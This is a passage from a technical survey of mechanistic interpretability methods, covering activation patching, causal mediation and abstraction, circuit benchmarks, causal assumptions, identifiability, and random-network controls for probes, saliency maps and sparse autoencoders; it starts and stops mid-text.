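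In the first layer, Head 0 and Head 2 both scored 0.22, so their scores gave no reason to think one mattered more than the other. Ablating Head 0 had almost no effect, but ablating Head 2 moved the model's predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, roughly five times as much as ablating any other head at any layer. In a second set of tables, where the answer was the square of the sum of 50 columns, the two heads scored 0.22 and 0.24, and again only Head 2 had a substantial effect in the first layer.

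Patching alone would not have revealed the contrast. On the first set of tables, restoring a single head had its greatest effect in the middle or later layers, and that effect was similar for all three heads, between 0.20 and 0.23 standard deviations. Removing head 2 did the most damage in the first layer, but restoring it had the greatest effect in the seventh. These results are compatible because removing a head tests whether it is necessary, while restoring it tests whether it is sufficient.

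The study also shows how patching scores can mislead. On the 50-column tables, restoring Head 1 in the last layer gave a recovery of −25.5%, so the clean value moved the prediction further from the clean answer. One way of corrupting those tables produced almost no average gap between clean and corrupted runs. Gupta and colleagues discarded the resulting percentages, which looked large but changed with the random seed. They also restored the entire residual stream after each layer, recovered about 100% every time, and interpreted this as consistent with a highly distributed representation. But any network of this design would give that result, because its later layers depend only on the stream.

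The finding about Heads 0 and 2 is a sound counterexample to the idea that selective attention shows that a head is important. It doesn't establish much about TabPFN in general, since it comes from two artificial datasets, the effects are small, and the paper doesn't specify what value replaced the ablated heads.

### From mediation to causal models

In their survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) describe how probes became the usual way to study language models between 2017 and 2019, often without any causal check. Some researchers were already changing activations by then, but the survey credits Vig and colleagues (2020) with making causal methods popular.

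Vig and colleagues borrowed causal mediation analysis from statistics. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects their disease. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through aspirin, which is the mediator. In a network, a change of input corresponds to the drug, and an attention head or neuron corresponds to the aspirin.

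Their example is GPT-2's stereotypes about jobs. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. The total effect of changing the word is the proportional change in this ratio, $13.1/0.14 - 1 \approx 92.6$. A researcher can then divide it for any component:

- For the direct effect, the researcher changes "nurse" to "man" but holds the component at the value it had for "nurse".
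- For the indirect effect, the researcher leaves "nurse" in place but gives the component the value it has for "man".

Measuring an indirect effect is the same operation as activation patching. Mediation analysis added a definition of what the patch measures. Vig and colleagues also found that the effects were concentrated in a few attention heads. On sentences with a pronoun that could refer to either of two workers, changing the attention of 10 heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as changing all 144.

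Mediation analysis can show that a component carries an effect without showing what the component computes. Atticus Geiger and colleagues addressed this in 2021 with causal abstraction. The researcher writes a hypothesis as a small causal model, an algorithm with named variables, and pairs each variable with some part of the network. To test the hypothesis, the researcher performs an interchange intervention. They replace a variable in the algorithm with its value on another input, make the matching replacement in the paired part of the network, and check whether the two outputs agree.

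*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with addition. The usual addition algorithm carries a one for 17 + 25, because 7 and 5 make more than 9, but carries nothing for 30 + 47. If the researcher runs the algorithm on 17 + 25 with the carry set to its value for 30 + 47, the answer is 32 instead of 42. The researcher then runs the network on 17 + 25, but replaces the activations thought to hold the carry with their values from 30 + 47. If the network also answers 32, this supports the hypothesis that those activations hold the carry.

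This is a demanding test, because 32 is the answer to neither sum. A patch that damaged the network would be unlikely to produce it, and a patch that copied over the other answer would produce 77. The test can also provide evidence against a plausible hypothesis. Even with the best layer and method, Llama-3.1's outputs matched the carrying algorithm's predictions on only 65% of trials, and Gemma-2's matched no more often than chance. Mueller and colleagues conclude that these models may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a form the methods cannot find. The evidence was much stronger for the hypothesis that a model answers multiple-choice questions by first working out the position of the right option and then looking up its letter. Agreement on the position variable reached at least 91% in each of three models.

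Causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, made it easier to produce a corrupted run because the researcher doesn't need to write a second prompt. It adds random noise to the vectors for the words in the prompt so that the model can no longer recall a fact, then restores clean activations to see which ones let the model recall it again. Heimersheim and Nanda report that researchers have not used this noise much recently, because the results depend heavily on its strength. With slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still give the right answer.

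### A circuit for choosing a name

Later in 2022, Wang and colleagues tried to explain a behaviour of GPT-2 small from input to output. The model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". On 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

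To trace the behaviour, they introduced path patching. Ordinary patching changes a head's output for every later part of the network. Path patching changes it only along chosen routes, and the rest of the network receives the original output. This makes it possible to distinguish two arrangements that ordinary patching cannot. In the first, head A influences the answer only through head B. In the second, A writes to the answer directly, while B reads A's output and strengthens or weakens the result. Patching only the direct route from A to the answer has an effect only in the second arrangement.

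Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the answer:

1. Patching direct routes to the output revealed three heads, the name movers, which attend to "Mary" and copy it.
2. Patching routes into the part of those heads that controls where they look revealed four more heads, which turn their attention away from "John".
3. Patching routes into those four revealed heads that detect that "John" has appeared before, including two induction heads.

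The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Together they find the names, discard the repeated one, and output the one that remains.

The study is valuable largely because it tested its result so severely. Ablating every head outside the circuit preserved 87% of the full model's logit difference. This criterion, which the study called faithfulness, turned out to be too easy to meet, because a smaller circuit known to be missing some heads came even closer to the full model.

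They therefore added a criterion of completeness. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, then removing the same heads from the circuit and from the model should harm both equally. This held for heads chosen at random or by group. But the circuit failed in the worst case, where a search found heads whose removal left the circuit and the model 3.09 apart in logit difference, 87% of the original effect. The heads found by the search usually came from several groups at once, and Wang and colleagues left the explanation to later work.

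The circuit also led to a prediction. If the model picks the right name by detecting the repeated one, repeating both should cause more errors. The researchers added a middle sentence about Mary's day, so that both names appeared twice before the blank. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the errors did not come from simply adding text. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit. Even so, the result suggests that a causal account can yield predictions too, so people who value diagnostics for their predictions need not avoid interventions.

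At about the same time, Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed causal scrubbing, which tests a hypothesis about what information passes along each route. Researchers replace everything that the hypothesis treats as interchangeable and check that the model still performs as well. In the Nobel example, the hypothesis is that the route through the head carries only the presence of "Nobel" and the direct route to the neuron carries only the presence of "Peace". If so, a researcher can replace the first with its value from any phrase that begins with "Nobel", replace the second with its value from any phrase that ends with "Peace", and still get "Prize". If performance drops, the routes carry something that the hypothesis left out. In ordinary patching, by contrast, researchers usually replace something important and look for damage.

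### Comparing the methods

Until recently, most researchers tested new methods on one or two tasks with their own measures. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, compares methods on the same models and data. Its tasks are arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about coloured objects, school science questions, and the name task, which is still a common test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for example, uses the name task to study the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong.

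One part of the benchmark scores methods for finding circuits. Each method ranks the connections between components by importance. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, then 0.2%, and so on, and gives every other connection the value it has on a contrasting input. It then computes

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{empty})},$$

where $m$ is a logit difference and the empty circuit has every component ablated. This is the recovery score again, applied to a whole circuit. A perfect circuit has $f = 1$, and the benchmark reports the average distance from 1 across circuit sizes, so lower is better.

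Patching every connection separately takes too long in large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes. A variant that averages several such estimates, using integrated gradients, did best overall. The benchmark also includes information flow routes, a method without interventions that treats a connection as important if the vector one component writes closely resembles the vector the next one reads. Mueller and colleagues trained another small model to contain a known circuit, so the rankings can be checked directly against it. On this model, guessing would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

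| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow | too slow | 0.28 |

The first four columns of numbers give the distance on the name task. The ranking made without interventions was no better than a random one in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, though it beat random rankings in most other tests. These results appear to strongly favour interventions, but the benchmark itself scores a circuit by intervening on it, with the same contrasting inputs that the best methods use in their search. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity helps those methods.

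On the known circuit, which does not have this bias, the method without interventions matched the best overall method, while exact patching did worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did poorly because it takes so much compute that they had to use fewer examples, and because the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many together.

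*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports improvements from a competition built on the benchmark. One team improved its results by averaging the rankings of several methods. Another resampled the training examples and discarded connections that helped in some samples and hurt in others. Both techniques make estimated effects more reliable, which is evidently a concern even for researchers with full control of the network.

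The benchmark therefore supports part of the case for interventions. Someone who claims that a circuit produces a behaviour should intervene to test it, and the tests of the name circuit show how much a careful researcher can learn this way. Interventions may not always be the best way to find the circuit, however. Correlations that are easy to compute may be a reasonable way to choose candidates, provided that an intervention then tests them.

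## The case for stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

A successful intervention shows that changing one part of a network changed the output. Calling that part "the mechanism" implies that the network needs it and that no rival account would have passed the same tests. The claim usually also covers untested inputs. The experiment supports these further claims only under assumptions, such as that the network has no second route to the same answer. Researchers who take this view agree that a causal claim requires an intervention, but they object that papers seldom state the assumptions, so readers can't check them.

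### Pearl's ladder

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims by the three rungs of Judea Pearl's causal ladder: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. The paper's example is a chat model that refuses harmful requests. Let $y$ be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies, and let $h$ be the model's activations at some layer.

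- On the rung of association, the researcher asks whether $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$, that is, whether knowing the activations helps to predict refusal.
- On the rung of intervention, the researcher compares $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ with $p(y)$. The $do$ means that the researcher sets the activations to $\tilde h$ instead of waiting for them to take that value.
- On the rung of counterfactuals, the researcher takes one prompt $x_0$ that tricked the model into complying, and asks which $\tilde h$ would have made it refuse that prompt.

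| Rung | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Refusal is decodable from this layer | Whether the layer represents or computes refusal |
| Intervention | Changing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the refusal mechanism, and whether the result extends to new tricks |
| Counterfactual | This change would have produced a refusal on this run | Whether the same change works on other prompts |

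Rerunning a prompt with an edit in place shows only what that particular edit does. A claim on the top rung, such as that the model would have complied without a certain head, also depends on what the researcher holds fixed, because other heads may respond to the removal and freezing them can change the answer. Joshi and colleagues therefore treat necessity as a counterfactual claim, and describe the usual advice, to test both restoring and corrupting a component, as a practical step towards establishing it. One could argue that corrupting a component is an ordinary intervention and belongs on the middle rung, but either way the researcher has to say what stayed fixed.

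### Estimands and identifiability

Even evidence from the right rung may fit several explanations. Joshi and colleagues describe this problem with four terms from causal inference.

An estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if computed without error. A probe for refusal and an edit to the refusal direction have different estimands, because the probe measures how well a classifier can read refusal and the edit measures how much the output changes. The intervention class is the set of changes the researcher allows, such as replacing a head's activation with its value on another prompt. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that the available experiments cannot distinguish. An estimand is identifiable up to an equivalence class if it has the same value for every hypothesis in a class and different values for different classes. Measuring it then shows which class contains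 the correct hypothesis, but not which hypothesis in that class is correct.

For example, refusal may run through head A alone, or either A or another head B may be able to trigger it. A researcher who only ever restores A cannot tell these hypotheses apart, so they belong to one equivalence class. Corrupting A as well would distinguish them. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

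Some equivalence classes are very large. An autoencoder has an encoder $r$ that compresses an input and a decoder $q$ that rebuilds it, and it is trained to minimise the error $\lVert x - q(r(x)) \rVert^2$. For any invertible function $a$, the encoder $a^{-1} \circ r$ and the decoder $q \circ a$ have the same error, because $a$ and $a^{-1}$ cancel. One solution might have one coordinate for speech and one for music, while an equally good solution mixes speech and music in both coordinates. Sparse autoencoders add a penalty that favours solutions with few active coordinates, but Joshi and colleagues warn that several sparse solutions can still score about equally well. A low error therefore does not establish that a coordinate stands for a concept.

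### How often papers make their assumptions explicit

Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording could be read as a claim on a higher rung than the method could support. In a common case, the paper described a patching experiment as finding "the circuit". The rate was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain the mismatch.

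The exact figure deserves little weight. Claude Opus 4.5 did the main coding under human oversight, and when seven language models repeated the coding from fixed instructions, their rates ranged from 34% to 66%. Much of the result depends on how the coder interprets a few verbs. For example, "encodes" counts as a counterfactual claim under the coding instructions, but the checklist at the end of the same paper lists "X encodes Y" as an association. Joshi and colleagues say that the count measures the risk of misreading and is not evidence that the findings are unreliable.

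Lin and Liu looked for the assumptions themselves. After their audit of ten papers, they had two people code thirty papers and again found no section devoted to the assumptions behind a causal claim. In 19 of the thirty on a strict reading, and 26 on a permissive one, the paper offered a validation metric in place of such assumptions. A validation metric is a score for how well an explanation fits, such as the share of performance that a circuit preserves. Their objection is that a good score can leave the critical assumption untested:

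| Method | Usual score | Assumption that the score does not test |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in logit difference | The effect runs through the proposed route and no parallel one |
| Steering with a sparse-autoencoder feature | Change in behaviour | The feature is a basic unit of the network, and not one of many possible ways to divide its activations |
| Causal abstraction | Agreement between network and algorithm | The search found an alignment that was already there and did not create one |
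| Probing followed by ablation | Drop in performance | The variable sits in one place, so that removing it there would show |

The larger audit adds less evidence than its size suggests. Its coders often disagreed, and they read only abstracts and basic information about each paper, which can't show whether a paper has a section on assumptions. The finding about missing sections therefore rests mainly on the original ten papers, which Lin and Liu chose deliberately and one person coded. In the larger set, patching studies were the least likely to rely on a score alone, with only 2 of 7 doing so under the strict reading. Lin and Liu attribute this to earlier research on how patching can mislead.

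One proposal is for conferences to require each paper to say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim and, if so, which strategy supports it. The main text would number the assumptions behind the claim, give the evidence for each, and either test each assumption or name a finding that would count against it. It would also discuss how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

Lin and Liu's worked example is the circuit for choosing a name in GPT-2 small. A list of its assumptions would include that the circuit contains every route by which the model does the task, that patching does not activate a parallel route, and that the logit difference captures what matters about the behaviour. Lin and Liu fault the circuit's discoverers for not addressing the possibility of parallel routes, which seems unfair, because the paper they cite for that concern came out later. The discoverers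 had also tested whether their circuit was complete, and reported that it failed in the worst case. Researchers can examine an assumption without giving it its own section. Even so, a numbered list would have made it easier to see which assumption had failed and which ones nobody had tested.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

These assumptions matter more when more rival explanations would pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted these explanations in networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their first network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

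They searched in two ways. The first search started from the network. They listed every possible circuit, meaning every set of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output, and ran each circuit with everything else removed. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. For each one, they looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR. An interpretation counted as valid if each neuron's activation always matched the output of its assigned gate, given the values assigned to the neurons feeding into it. The circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

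The other search started from an algorithm. Several algorithms compute XOR, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms and used interchange interventions, which test causal abstraction, to look for groups of neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, and the search found 159 distinct ways to match them.

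In further networks that computed a single logic gate, as the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. Selecting for simplicity did not narrow the explanations to one either.

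Some of these counts are more worrying than others. Many of the 85 circuits probably overlap, since adding a harmless connection to a working circuit gives another working circuit. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from a small amount of added noise, so a circuit has few chances to fail. The result for the two algorithms is harder to dismiss, because both passed a demanding causal test even though they are different accounts of what the network computes.

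It is uncertain how far this carries over to language models. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers had only three neurons each. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why it would. That seems reasonable, although the far more varied inputs a language model has to handle should rule out many rival circuits.

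### Any algorithm in any network

In a causal abstraction, a variable of the algorithm may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often train an alignment map $\phi$, an invertible function that re-expresses the activations in new coordinates. To give the variable its value from another input, they apply $\phi$, replace the relevant coordinates with those from the other input, and apply $\phi^{-1}$ to convert back to activations. Most studies restrict $\phi$ to linear functions, based on the hypothesis that networks store information along directions in activation space. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this restriction.

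Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without it the test becomes trivial. If $\phi$ can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
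3. At every layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to pair with the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain why this works. Because every input produces distinct activations, the activations identify the input. A flexible enough map can use this information to make each swap produce activations that lead to whatever answer the algorithm requires, so the map can perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

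Sutter and colleagues then showed that such maps can be learned in practice. One small network was given two pairs of objects and had to judge whether the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, agreement with the proposed algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the intermediate results are easier to find early in the network. With non-linear maps, agreement was nearly perfect at every layer, so the apparent difference between early and late layers disappeared.

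On the name task, they trained maps for Pythia-410M. The model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map reached nearly perfect agreement at every checkpoint, including the one before training began. In practice, the maps could not match every algorithm to a network. For one of the algorithms they tried on the equality task, agreement stayed near 50% even with non-linear maps, which they attribute to the maps still not being flexible enough.

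Testing the map on sentences that contain none of the names used in training can reveal the problem. Agreement was low on such sentences. An ordinary split into training and test sentences would have missed this because the two sets share names. Researchers who use a flexible map should therefore test it on inputs that differ in kind from its training inputs.

Researchers therefore have to choose which maps to allow, and they can't settle that choice with data. Linear maps tracked the Pythia model's real performance more closely, which makes them look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot justify this intuition formally. They advise restricting the map to linear functions if researchers have reason to believe that the network stores the variable linearly. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*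 instead proposes using theories of language to limit which maps researchers may consider. Either restriction is an assumption about the network, and readers can learn little from an agreement score without knowing that assumption.

### What a certificate covers

An average score also depends on which inputs and interventions went into it. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, asks researchers to declare both in advance. If $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of inputs, $\Pi$ the distribution of interventions, and $Y$ a score between 0 and 1, the estimand is

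$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal D,\; I \sim \Pi}\big[\,Y(X, I)\,\big],$$

the average score over everything that the researcher could have drawn. The method certifies, at a chosen level of confidence, that $\theta$ is above some threshold.

If the researcher fixes the number of tests $n$ beforehand, the observed average lies within $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of $\theta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Getting within 0.05 at 95% confidence takes 738 tests. But many researchers look at results as they arrive and stop when they seem good enough, which makes this interval too narrow. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold simultaneously at every sample size, so the researcher can stop at any time. The researcher can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, as long as the average is weighted to correct for this. For example, an intervention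 drawn twice as often as it would be under $\Pi$ counts half as much.

One experiment shows how much the choice of $\Pi$ matters. Asiaee used several methods to reduce a layer from 512 units to 256 in a network that reads handwritten digits. Each test replaced the values of some of the remaining units with their values from another image, then checked whether the original and reduced networks still gave the same answer. Each unit had a probability $p$ of being replaced, so a test replaced about 26 units on average at $p = 0.1$ and 128 at $p = 0.5$.

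| How the 256 units were chosen or made | Agreement at $p = 0.1$ | Agreement at $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merge units with learned maps | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Keep units at random | 0.954 | 0.521 |

Under the milder swaps, all three reduced networks earned a certificate for agreement of at least 0.90, but none did under the stronger swaps. A report that gave the agreement without $p$ could have made the same reduced network look excellent or poor. The choice of inputs can matter as much. The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* gives an example in which an algorithm counts as a valid abstraction on one set of inputs but makes a wrong prediction on an input outside that set.

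A certificate does not establish that an explanation is the right one. Even the units kept at random received one. On the name task in GPT-2 small, Asiaee certified that a circuit of 3 heads and a circuit of 13 heads each recover at least 95% of the clean behaviour on average, although the circuit described earlier has 26. These cannot all be "the" circuit in the same sense. Asiaee says the method solves estimation (how large the effect is) but leaves open identification (whether the explanation captures the causal structure).

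### If a method works, does it need a guarantee?

Many researchers would reply that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control a network. Joshi and colleagues list successes achieved without unique explanations. Concepts that researchers extracted from a chess program improved the play of grandmasters, and adding a direction to a language model's activations can make it refuse requests. Méloux and colleagues also take this reply seriously. Physicists can write classical mechanics in Lagrangian or Hamiltonian form. The two versions describe the world in terms of different basic entities but predict the same observations, and this has not held back physics.

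Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test supports a wider conclusion only if researchers can rule out explanations that would pass the test but fail in use. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stopped working when someone rephrased the question, and probes that failed on new kinds of data. An analysis of identifiability can reveal such a weakness in advance. For instance, if a text's sentiment and topic always change together in the training examples, no method can separate them using those examples alone, and a direction labelled "sentiment" may well fail on a new topic. The researcher then knows to collect examples in which only one of them changes.

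This answer is a convincing argument for asking the question, but it gives less reason to expect that the theory will prevent failures. The theory's guarantees hold only if their assumptions do, and Joshi and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether their framework predicts failures before they happen.

The demand for stated assumptions is also easier to meet than the demand for uniqueness. Lin and Liu would exempt any paper that describes its results without causal words, so an engineer who reports that a method works would not have to add anything. They concede that a required section on assumptions could turn into boilerplate. A post on the forum LessWrong, *your causal variables are irreducibly subjective*, similarly recommends that researchers publish, along with their code, how they chose and labeled their variables, because someone has to do this before any causal analysis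 can begin.

How uniquely someone must identify a mechanism depends on what they want to do with it. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a classifier needs only enough structure to separate two groups, that steering a model requires the right group of directions, and that editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual direction. Any of several circuits that predict a network's behaviour equally well is enough to forecast it, but deleting one of them may not remove the behaviour, because the network may produce it through another.

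## Scrambled and untrained controls

Before choosing among explanations of a network, a researcher can check whether a diagnostic would look the same if the proposed mechanism were absent. The researcher destroys the structure that the mechanism depends on, keeps as much else as possible unchanged, and measures again.

In the invented recipe example, one head gave 0.74 of its attention to the word after the earlier "flour". If every test list has the same length, the head may just be attending a fixed number of words back. The researcher can replace the earlier "flour" with "salt" and change nothing else. If the share stays near 0.74, the head's attention to that word doesn't depend on the repetition.

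| What the researcher does | What this destroys | What it keeps | What a surviving signal suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffles labels | The link between each input and its label | The inputs, the activations and the frequency of each label | The method can fit arbitrary labels |
| Randomises weights | Everything the network learned | The architecture and the inputs | Inputs and architecture are enough |
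| Swaps activations between inputs | The link between an activation and its own input | Values that the network really produces | The content of this input doesn't matter |
| Perturbs the training recipe | The feature of training that supposedly builds the mechanism | The architecture, the data and the amount of training | Something else in training produces the signal |

A control can also destroy too much information to distinguish between explanations. In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort points into two groups, using labelled examples in the input. Accuracy was 78.3%, and it fell to 49.6% when the labels were shuffled. They take this to rule out that the model just clusters similar points. But only the labels show which group is which, so any method, including clustering, would have fallen to chance.

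In *Beyond Depth Truncation*, Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026) used a control more closely matched than a scrambled or untrained network. They studied a language model that applies the same layers repeatedly, and suspected that stopping it early hurts performance partly because its output stage was trained at only one depth. This mismatch accounted for 29.9% of the apparent benefit of depth. After 1,000 more training steps at varying depths, the share fell to 5.1%. The share barely changed in a second copy trained for the same number of extra steps at a fixed depth, so extra training alone can't explain the fall.

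### Control tasks for probes

Early work on probes compared them to thermometers, which passively take readings at many places in a network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) instead compares them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. If a probe is powerful enough to learn a task by itself, its accuracy reveals little about the network.

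Their remedy was the control task. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes how to build one for parts of speech. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "walk" might become a preposition, and then relabels the whole corpus accordingly. Each word keeps its tag throughout, but the tags have no linguistic meaning. A probe can succeed only by learning which word goes with which tag. The measure of interest is

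$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}.$$

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were about as accurate as probes with a hidden layer on part-of-speech tagging, but more selective, because they were worse at memorising arbitrary tags. Accuracy alone would have made the two kinds of probe look equally informative. The probes with a hidden layer were more accurate on a harder task, predicting which words in a sentence depend on each other. Hewitt and Liang could make these probes more selective with a small loss of accuracy, but dropout, the most popular way to constrain them, often didn't help.

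Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) shows that low selectivity is harder to interpret. Its probe, which works by prompting the language model, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, yet a comparison with random networks suggested the opposite. The paper traces the conflict to the assumption that activations can't help with a control task. This assumption is doubtful because a random tag depends on the word's identity, which activations usually encode.

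Researchers can also design a control around the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on activations from a model's written reasoning to predict which activations will recover the answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the success labels among activations from the same position, which keeps the success rate at each position but breaks the link between labels and individual activations.

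Selectivity here is a difference between ranking scores, and guessing gives a ranking score of 0.5. Selectivity against the shuffled labels was positive for all 50 probes in the main analysis, averaging 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes therefore detect something beyond position. Researchers test separately whether the model uses it, by erasing the direction that the probe reads.

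### Randomising the weights

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued that the map should change when the network's weights do, because the weights hold everything the network has learned. For the function $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, a gradient-based map is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights give a new map. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from real networks before and after randomising all the weights at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or in one layer at a time.

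According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, failed these controls because their maps did not depend on the network's weights or on whether it had trained on real or shuffled labels. A map can therefore look convincing because it traces the outlines in the picture.

Three years later, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's result depends on the images used. Its images contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the object that each trained network relied on, and these maps differed visibly from the maps it produced for a random network. If an image contains only one object, good maps of any network may highlight the same place, so the original failure was partly due to the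 test.

### Interpretable features in random transformers

Sparse autoencoders rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions called features. They produce too many features to check by hand, so researchers automate the scoring. One language model describes the text that activates a feature, and a model then uses the description to predict which tokens activate it.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on scrambled versions of the same models. In the largest model, the scores came out as follows:

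| Weights | Vector for each token | Interpretability score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | High |
| Random, with the trained mean and variance | Trained | Similar to the trained model |
| Random, with the trained mean and variance | Random, but the same at every occurrence | Similar to the trained model |
| Trained | Fresh noise at every occurrence | Near chance |

The scores stayed high when everything the model had learned was removed, but dropped when each token no longer had a consistent vector. They seem to depend largely on whether activations preserve token identity. The result doesn't hold for the smallest model, whose random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess games in which autoencoders extracted much more from trained networks than from random ones.

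Heap and colleagues did separate the trained model from the random ones with a different diagnostic, which measures how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. In the trained model, the spread grew in later layers, as expected if features become more abstract. In the random models it stayed low, because most features responded to only one token or a few. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score cannot establish that autoencoders find something extra in trained models, which leaves open the possibility that they do.

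Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the network unchanged and fixed part of the autoencoder at random values, either its directions or the patterns that activate its features, and trained the rest. In another version, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The restricted autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on probing with a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

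Editing is an intervention, so intervention-based scores can also fail to distinguish learned structure. But the restricted autoencoders aren't fully random, since part of each one still learns, and even a similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. A separate, more direct test used artificial data, where the true features were known. When those features varied in frequency, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of them while explaining about 71% of the variation in the data.

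### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. They found places in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotions in the photographs. Some places passed by chance because the researchers tested so many and deliberately left out the usual correction for multiple comparisons.

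Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has the same weakness. They ran 300 film-review sentences through a BERT language model with random weights. Some activations correlated with review sentiment at the conventional 5% significance level, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations, but not the probe's success.

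Their remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and compare it with what the same method finds in networks that lack the mechanism. Suppose a method gives a score $T_{\text{obs}}$ on the real network and scores $T_1, \ldots, T_B$ on $B$ randomised ones. Then

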